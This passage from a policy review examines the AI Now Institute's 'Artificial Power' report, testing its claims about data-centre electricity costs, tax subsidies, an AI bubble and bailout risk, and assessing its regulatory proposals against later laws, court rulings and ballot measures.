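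The likely reason is that a grid's fixed costs don't depend much on how much electricity people use. Suppose those costs are $1 billion a year. Spread over 10 billion kilowatt-hours, they add 10 cents to each, but over 12.5 billion they add only 8 cents. Growth in demand lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour in this way while there is spare capacity, but not once it requires expensive new plants and lines.

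The two findings are compatible because the Berkeley data end in 2024, before PJM's first very high auction price took effect in June 2025. A statewide average can also fall because large users, who pay less per unit, take a larger share of the power, so it is weak evidence of whether households are paying more than their share.

### Special rates and Georgia's 37 percent

Households can also end up paying for technology companies' discounts. *Extracting Profits from the Public*, by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard, describes utilities that offer large technology companies special contracts and may then raise other customers' rates to make up the difference. Regulators have to approve some of these contracts, but usually nobody contests them. Many of the terms are secret, which makes it hard to calculate how much money has moved from other customers to the technology companies. A data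 centre can also pay less towards the cost of the grid by cutting its electricity use during the hours when the utility measures demand.

The AI Now Institute cites Georgia as a case where this has already happened. It writes that six rate increases in less than two years raised ordinary bills by 37 percent "due to additional power demand" from data centres. The Capitol Beat news story behind the figure reports the six increases but doesn't give that cause. It says that "at the same time" data centres were driving demand for 3,300 megawatts of new capacity, though it also quotes a state senator, Chuck Hufstetler, who said consumers were paying for the centres' power.

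Most of the increase came from elsewhere. By January 2025 the average household was paying about $43 a month more than at the start of 2023, according to the Georgia Recorder's *Georgia Power bills set to rise again Jan. 1* (2024). Fuel accounted for about $15.94 of that, because Georgia Power had spent $2.1 billion more on fuel than expected, mostly due to rising natural gas prices. Two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant added $5.42 and $8.95, AP reported. These three approved charges come to about $30, or 70 percent of the increase.

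Vogtle's problems began long before the AI boom. Filings at the Georgia Public Service Commission show that by January 2016 the company had asked more than once to change the project's terms because of delays and higher costs. Forecast growth in industrial customers reduced the 2025 increase by $97 million, to $306 million. Data centres may have contributed to the remaining $13 a month, but they did not cause a 37 percent rise.

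Georgians' bills could still rise later. In December 2025 regulators approved about 9,900 megawatts of new supply. Georgia Power promises in *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025) that this will save a typical household about $102 a year, but critics quoted in Athens CEO's *Georgia Senate GOP Targets Data Centers* (2026) said the contract terms could leave the public paying for the expansion. Hufstetler told the Georgia Recorder (2026) that the regulators' protections would not necessarily cover every cost. For now bills are going down a little. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) expected a cut of $4.03 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, during a three-year freeze on rates.

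The institute also objects to technology companies' growing presence in the energy business. Microsoft is backing the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Google has invested in the geothermal company Fervo, and Amazon has put money into hydrogen. This is the weakest of the institute's five arguments about higher public costs, because a company that pays for new supply, as Bowring wants data centres to do, leaves more of the existing supply for everyone else. The objection makes more sense when a data centre takes the output of a plant that already serves other customers.

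### What Indiana gives up

Since 2019 Indiana has exempted data centres from sales tax on electricity and, for up to 50 years, on equipment. Residents pay 7 percent. The utility Indiana Michigan Power estimated that electricity for a 1,000-megawatt data centre would cost $492.6 million a year. Sales tax on that would be about $34.5 million a year, or roughly $1.7 billion over 50 years.

The arithmetic is right, but the total is based on the price of power and the amount the centre uses staying the same for 50 years. It also counts a dollar in 2075 as equal to a dollar today. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the same payments are worth about $630 million now. Most importantly, the total is lost revenue only if the centre would have come to Indiana without the exemption.

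The institute cites conflicting evidence on whether financial incentives affect where companies build data centres. A Microsoft executive who chooses sites told the *New York Times* that he couldn't think of one "that was decided on a set of tax incentives". But Meta's $10 billion project in Louisiana was reportedly a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption, and companies have often testified that electricity prices affect where they build. One explanation is that tax breaks no longer decide much because nearly every plausible state offers them. The institute counted at least 32 states that do, and a later CNBC investigation found 37 with exemptions specifically for data centres, according to Common Dreams. A state that dropped its exemption alone might lose projects, but if all of them did so together, they would probably lose very few.

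Texas could forgo $1 billion in tax revenue in 2025, and the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First has counted more than $6 billion in subsidies for Amazon's data centres, including a $4.3 billion deal in one Indiana county. States mostly justify these subsidies by pointing to jobs. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites Indiana Michigan Power's finding that data centres create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. Other local taxes, which the $1.7 billion calculation leaves out, could still make a project worthwhile.

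Companies have also lobbied against laws that would make them pay more. In January 2025, Virginia legislators from both parties proposed several data centre bills on issues such as transparency and how to divide costs. A political committee linked to the industry's lobby group gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. All but one of the bills failed, and the governor vetoed the remaining bill, which merely allowed local impact assessments, as "unnecessary red tape". In Oregon, the companies complained that a bill creating a separate class of electricity customer would single them out. The institute calls this ironic, since they ask utilities for special treatment when it lowers their rates. Oregon still passed the bill in June 2025.

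### The quarrel with "abundance"

The abundance movement is a loose group of writers and politicians who think America makes it too hard to build homes, power lines and other things people need. Ezra Klein, one of its best-known writers, calls the approach "supply-side progressivism". Brennan and colleagues call it "a very convenient tool" for AI companies that want more energy. They warn of an "uneasy alliance" in which looser rules, meant to speed up clean power, help fossil fuels instead. In April 2025 Trump cited demand from data centres in an order to expand coal mining.

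Most of the evidence in "Artificial Power" concerns people other than Klein and his co-author, Derek Thompson. The report quotes legislators who disparaged wind and solar at a congressional hearing, and it describes trade groups that prefer nuclear power. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that Klein and Thompson want to cut fossil fuels from 60 percent of the energy supply to almost nothing. In line with that goal, the abundance movement's answer to the report is that faster permits for clean power would let the grid absorb new demand without burning more coal.

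The PJM auctions give the abundance movement some support, because obstacles to building helped turn new demand into such high prices. But adding supply does not determine who pays for it. If a state quickly approves power plants for data centres that never open, its ratepayers could have to pay for those plants sooner. Brennan and colleagues are right that permitting reform needs rules for sharing costs, though the abundance argument is compatible with such rules.

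### Is it a bubble?

Brennan and colleagues call the AI industry "a bubble" and write that no profitable uses exist "or are even on the horizon". OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion, and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion while they valued it at $61.5 billion.

In its second chapter, "Artificial Power" undermines its own claim about profitable uses by explaining that Meta and Google can use AI to produce and select the most effective advertisements at almost no extra cost. An endnote cites Meta's forecast for its generative AI revenue in 2035, but misprints the upper estimate of $1.4 trillion as $4.1 trillion. Such forecasts deserve suspicion, but advertising is already extremely profitable.

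OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than the report's tone suggests. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion the year before. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. Annualised revenue scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, so it is higher than what a fast-growing company has actually earned, and it excludes costs.

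It is unclear why the companies lose money. Brennan and colleagues write that they "bleed money for every user they gain", which would mean that growth increases their losses. But a company could also earn money on its current users and spend more than that on training its next model. Its losses would then be an investment, possibly a bad one. The total losses quoted in the report are consistent with both explanations.

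Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, 62 percent more than a year earlier, and net income of $31.9 billion. About 90 percent of the revenue came from data centres. Nvidia's sales are other companies' spending on AI, so they are evidence that the boom is real, but they could be just as high in the last year of a bubble.

The forecast that no profitable uses were in sight now looks wrong. It is still unclear whether investors have paid too much, because that depends on profits many years away.

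### Too big to fail

Brennan and colleagues think AI companies are working towards becoming too big to fail, which means their collapse would do so much damage that the government would have to rescue them. Seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500 stock index in 2025, so a crash in their share prices would hurt anyone whose pension is invested in the index.

"Artificial Power" is less convincing on Stargate. It presents the project as the industry doubling down "within weeks" of DeepSeek's success, but Trump announced it on 21 January 2025, six days before the DeepSeek sell-off, so it cannot have been a response to the shock. The report also uses Stargate as an example of industrial policy that underwrites investment, though elsewhere it counts the planned $500 billion as private money. Trump's endorsement was valuable, but it did not commit the government to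 covering investors' losses.

OpenAI came close to asking for a federal guarantee in November 2025. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal backstop, a government promise to cover lenders' losses, could help finance the company's data centres. She withdrew the remark within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other companies would replace any that failed. A few days earlier, though, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

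Sacks's argument is good for the failure of a single AI developer, but weaker if several fail at once or if the losses spread to the lenders and utilities that built for them. The large cloud companies have other businesses to fall back on and can put ordinary data centres to other uses, though specialised AI servers are harder to repurpose. These companies also lease some of their space and can decline to renew, which moves part of the risk to landlords.

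Public money has reached the industry's suppliers more readily than AI developers. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paid for mostly with grants it had already promised the company. That November the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation, which is restarting the reactor at Three Mile Island and has a 20-year contract to sell the electricity to Microsoft. Neither deal bailed out an AI company, and the public could make money on both. But the loan fits the pattern Brennan and colleagues describe, because taxpayers now carry some of the risk of restarting a power plant for Microsoft, which could have paid for it.

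## The rules and campaigns the report proposes

Brennan and colleagues call the struggle over AI "a fight about power, not progress". The last chapter of "Artificial Power", *A Roadmap for Action*, sets out the campaigns they would run and the practices they would ban. Since June 2025, some of these ideas have become law, candidates have won elections on others, and some have failed in court. No lawmaker, judge or company appears to be on record as having acted because of the report, and many of the ideas are older than it.

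### Pay, bills and unions

"Artificial Power" predicts that people will organise against AI companies once they see the effect on their own pay and bills. It argues that most people don't see it yet, partly because the best-known warnings about AI concern biased algorithms or human extinction. The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues give this some support.

The chapter picks three issues to start with: anger at DOGE, local opposition to data centres, and algorithmic prices and wages. Companies set these prices and wages by using personal data to estimate the most a customer will pay or the least a worker will accept. A company might offer two drivers different pay for the same trip.

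Unions are the main source of leverage. Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow at the institute who wrote this part of the report, argues that workers are the first to see where a tool fails and can refuse as a group to use it. At the hospital group Kaiser Permanente, nurses stopped the rollout of Epic's Acuity system, which they said underestimated how sick patients were and therefore how many nurses were needed. Kaiser then had to set up an oversight committee. In Pennsylvania, a local of the Service Employees International Union reached an agreement with Governor Josh Shapiro in March 2025. The agreement gives a board of workers oversight of the state's generative AI, keeps a person involved at every step and requires checks for discrimination.

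Neither group needed a new law. But the Kaiser account comes from the nurses' union, and nurses have an interest in higher staffing whatever the software recommends. They also had a reason to check the software's output, while most of the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model did not check that model's output.

The strategy's main weakness is that it reaches few people. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and Dehlendorf calls membership in the technology industry "negligible". People who apply for benefits or rent a flat have no union to bargain over the software used to assess them. Legislation could protect them, but even laws that protect workers are hard to pass. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people.

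### Flat prohibitions

The institute drew up its "zero-trust" agenda in August 2023 with two campaign groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Accountable Tech. Under the agenda, governments would immediately enforce existing laws, write simple prohibitions, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems work and do no harm.

The prohibitions are "bright-line rules", which apply without case-by-case assessment of risk. They would ban emotion detection, social scoring, the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages, AI denials of health insurance claims, the replacement of public school teachers with AI, and sexual or election-related deepfakes. Congress could pass such bans, but state legislatures are more likely to.

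The usual alternative to a ban is to require companies to audit their systems or assess the risks. The AI Now Institute objects that enforcing such requirements takes a regulator with enough expertise, and that they have often strengthened the largest companies. Under a ban, the regulator only has to find out whether a company did the forbidden thing. Safeguards also can't prevent some harms. Software that correctly works out the lowest pay each driver will accept harms drivers because it is accurate, so it could pass an audit for accuracy.

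A flat ban on personalised pricing can also hurt some poorer customers, because a shop that can tell who won't pay full price may offer them a discount. The best reply is that discounts for students or pensioners don't require surveillance, since everyone can see who qualifies, though some people would still lose a discount. The institute adds that where a state allows exceptions, the business should have to prove that one applies.

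Bright-line rules can also be unclear. If the law says insurers may not use AI to deny claims, an insurer could have software recommend denials and an employee approve each one in seconds. A California law in force since January 2025 instead requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary, but a hurried clinician could formally comply without reviewing the case carefully. The definition of AI matters too, since a ban limited to AI might have missed Michigan's wage-averaging rule. Lawmakers would do better to regulate the decision, whatever kind of software makes it.

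States have moved more cautiously on prices than the institute wanted. Legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois had introduced bills on algorithmic prices or wages before the report came out. New York had already passed a law that requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. That law took effect in November 2025. California's October 2025 law addresses a different problem, competitors using shared software to coordinate their prices.

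### Duties for developers, and who checks them

Andreessen Horowitz has argued that the law should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. The institute answers that a hospital or agency often can't follow the law without information that only the developer has. It wants developers of foundation models to publish details of their training data. Every company in the supply chain would document how it had reduced risks and disclose those it could not address, and each application would have to be tested for its intended use before release. In power grids, nuclear plants and the military, the institute would prohibit foundation models until they passed the tests that engineers apply to other safety-critical systems.

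Congress or the states could impose these duties by law, and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration could apply them in their own fields. Companies object that training data is a trade secret and that the paperwork is burdensome. Lighter requirements for small developers would partly address these objections, but the chapter rules out any broad exemption.

The report also argues that companies should not be "grading [their] own homework". In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. The institute wants enforcement agencies to have their own technical staff, and it wants a law requiring companies to submit to independent testing.

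The companies have since moved partly in this direction voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

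Outsiders with this kind of access can find embarrassing problems. METR reported in October 2026 that when two outside researchers began testing OpenAI's safeguards, the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. But the companies chose their evaluators, and no law requires the companies to keep them. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the government, which can punish a bank. The evaluators also concentrate on dangerous behaviour by models. According to the chapter, this sort of testing overlooks the exploitation of workers and consumers.

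Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to the institute's demand that companies prove safety first. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It comes closest to the independence that "Artificial Power" asks for, but it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

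None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026. All of them target the most advanced models, so they would leave most of the chapter's prohibitions to the states.

### Deleting models

The institute prefers a remedy that makes a company delete data it had no right to use and every model trained on that data, because a fine lets the company keep whatever it built. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed this remedy in 2021 on Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures, and in 2022 on Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data. The FTC could do so again without waiting for Congress.

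The chapter also states that a court "ruled" against Amazon in a case about children's voice recordings on Alexa. Amazon in fact settled for $25 million and denied breaking the law.

Everalbum and Kurbo were small companies with models that few others depended on. Deleting a leading language model because a small part of its training data was unlawful would break products at thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong, and engineers have no reliable way to remove one source's influence without retraining. Deletion makes more sense as a threat, because a company at risk of losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars has a good reason to check its data before training. A regulator could reserve deletion for companies that broke the law knowingly.

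In the largest case so far, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors over pirated books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

### Separating the clouds from the models

Large cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers, while investing in some of them and competing with others. "Artificial Power" proposes structural separation, a legal ban on one company owning businesses at several levels of the supply chain. Cloud companies would have to leave the market for foundation models, large technology companies would have to spin off their cloud businesses, and chip designers could no longer invest in AI developers. Google, for example, could not own both its cloud business and Gemini. Milder rules would stop cloud companies from favouring their own products or using customers'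 data to build rival ones.

Only Congress could impose this on the whole industry. Courts can break up a company, but only after finding that it broke the law.

Separation could slow investment, since OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from the big cloud companies. A ban on partnerships alone might even help Google, which can develop models in-house, because its rivals would lose their backers. The order of reforms therefore matters, but the chapter does not give one. Supporters of separation can fairly reply that developers with billions in revenue can now borrow from other lenders or sell shares to other investors, and pay for computing like any other customer.

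Opponents also warn that breakups would help China, where companies such as Alibaba both run cloud services and build models. The institute replies with an argument from Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, that protecting a national champion from competition makes it worse. Khan gave Boeing as the example, but Boeing's decline also had other causes. Neither side has good evidence on how breakups would affect AI research.

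Brennan and colleagues hoped for bolder rulings than the courts have delivered. In June 2025 they celebrated "major legal wins" in the government's cases against Google and Meta. The Justice Department had proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and it wanted the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It had also proposed making Google give up its stakes in AI companies, but dropped that proposal in March 2025. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors.

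Mehta was cautious partly because he thought AI companies had become serious competitors to Google in search. "Artificial Power" points out that these companies depend on the tech giants to reach customers. Both views are partly right, since ChatGPT won users from Google while running on Microsoft's servers.

The FTC's trial against Meta had only just ended when the report came out, and the judge had not yet ruled. The FTC had argued that Meta kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed.

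### Rules and pauses for data centres

The chapter's proposals on electricity are its most practical. A separate rate class would let regulators charge data centres for the power plants and lines that utilities build for them. Long contracts with minimum payments would make a data centre pay its share even if it closed early. Quarterly public reports on water and energy use would help states plan. Utility commissions can often set rates and contract terms, and legislatures can require the reports. Oregon's law of June 2025 creates a separate rate class and requires contracts of at least ten years with minimum payments, although the bill was already moving through the legislature when the report appeared.

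The institute would also repeal or cap tax exemptions and require new data centres to run on new renewable power from the same grid. It rejects new nuclear plants along with fossil fuels. Excluding nuclear plants makes the requirement much harder to meet, and the chapter gives no reason for doing so.

The chapter proposes stopping or slowing construction until protections like these are in place. The institute cites campaigners in Indiana who called for a moratorium in October 2024. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one. Governor Kathy Hochul paused data centres of at least 50 megawatts for a year (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul decided to act alone (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The trade press valued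 the development she halted at $10 billion.

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against data centres in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Granville and Urbana in Ohio banned data centres outright, while Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A university poll in October had found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban.

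Some winners of larger races could do more. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the next governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses, and that Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. Ruddock, who sympathises with the campaigners, acknowledges that a statewide victory rarely depends on a single issue. The local measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centres.

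Ruddock writes that Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz, spent millions on the elections and achieved little. The chapter had suggested that campaigners might find common ground on antitrust with venture capital firms like Andreessen Horowitz, but its warning that such firms mainly protect their own investments has proved more accurate.

A local ban may just send the data centre elsewhere. That still spares the town the noise and the demand for water, but it may not hold down electricity bills. Ohio and Pennsylvania are both on the PJM grid, so a project that moves from one to the other still adds to demand in the same capacity auctions. Campaigners can answer that developers run out of alternatives as more places refuse, and that a pause gives regulators time to write the rules on costs before utilities start building. New York will test the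 second point if it has those rules ready when its one-year pause ends.

### Innovation without AI at the centre

The chapter ends with a case for public investment in technology that draws on a disappointing earlier attempt. In 2021 a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that consolidation in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness, and proposed public computing for researchers. The proposal became the National AI Research Resource, which launched as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot gave more than 300 researchers computing power or data, but much of this help came from the companies whose dominance had prompted the idea. Nvidia offered $24 million in computing, partly on servers belonging to the large cloud companies, and OpenAI offered $1 million in credits.

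Brennan and colleagues conclude that public money spent on large-scale AI will keep flowing back to the same companies, so governments should reject that approach to AI altogether. They want governments to fund research that the market neglects, hire public experts who can ask whether AI is the right tool, keep the money away from military projects and attach climate and labour conditions to it. They also suggest considering technologies other than AI, such as secure communications.

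"Artificial Power" criticizes other proposals for public AI for lacking "specificity, vision", but its own proposal has the same problem, with no budget and hardly any examples of what to build. Its advice to reject large models has also become harder to justify since they began to settle open problems in mathematics, because a university that followed it would give up a useful research tool. A public computing cluster that also runs large models would be less consistent with the report's position but easier to defend. California took a step towards one in September 2025, when SB 53 set up a group to plan a cluster called CalCompute, a proposal the chapter had mentioned as a promising place to campaign.

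### Allies and critics

Campaign groups were the report's most receptive audience. On 22 July 2025, the day before Trump published his AI Action Plan, more than 90 organisations launched a "People's AI Action Plan", which the AI Now Institute helped organise. The institute's list of signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union, Friends of the Earth, Oxfam America and Public Citizen. Nearly twenty of the signatories had people among the report's contributors, so the list is better evidence of the strength of an existing alliance than of new support.

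Despite its name, the plan contains no agreed policies. It leaves those to its members, whose priorities differ. The Open Markets Institute used the launch to call for structural separation, while other members work mainly on children's safety, disability rights or pollution. The lack of agreed policies made the plan easy to sign, but it also left legislators without a proposal to vote on.

Press coverage was mostly friendly. The technology podcast Equity interviewed Kak and Myers West, and so did Computer Says Maybe, whose host, Alix Dunn, had contributed to the report. Detailed critical reviews are hard to find, and the most serious objections to these proposals come from disputes over similar laws.

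The institute has since reached a larger audience. In October 2026 it hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York with the media organisation More Perfect Union. Mayor Mamdani backed a major expansion of the state's data centre moratorium there, though only the state can expand it.
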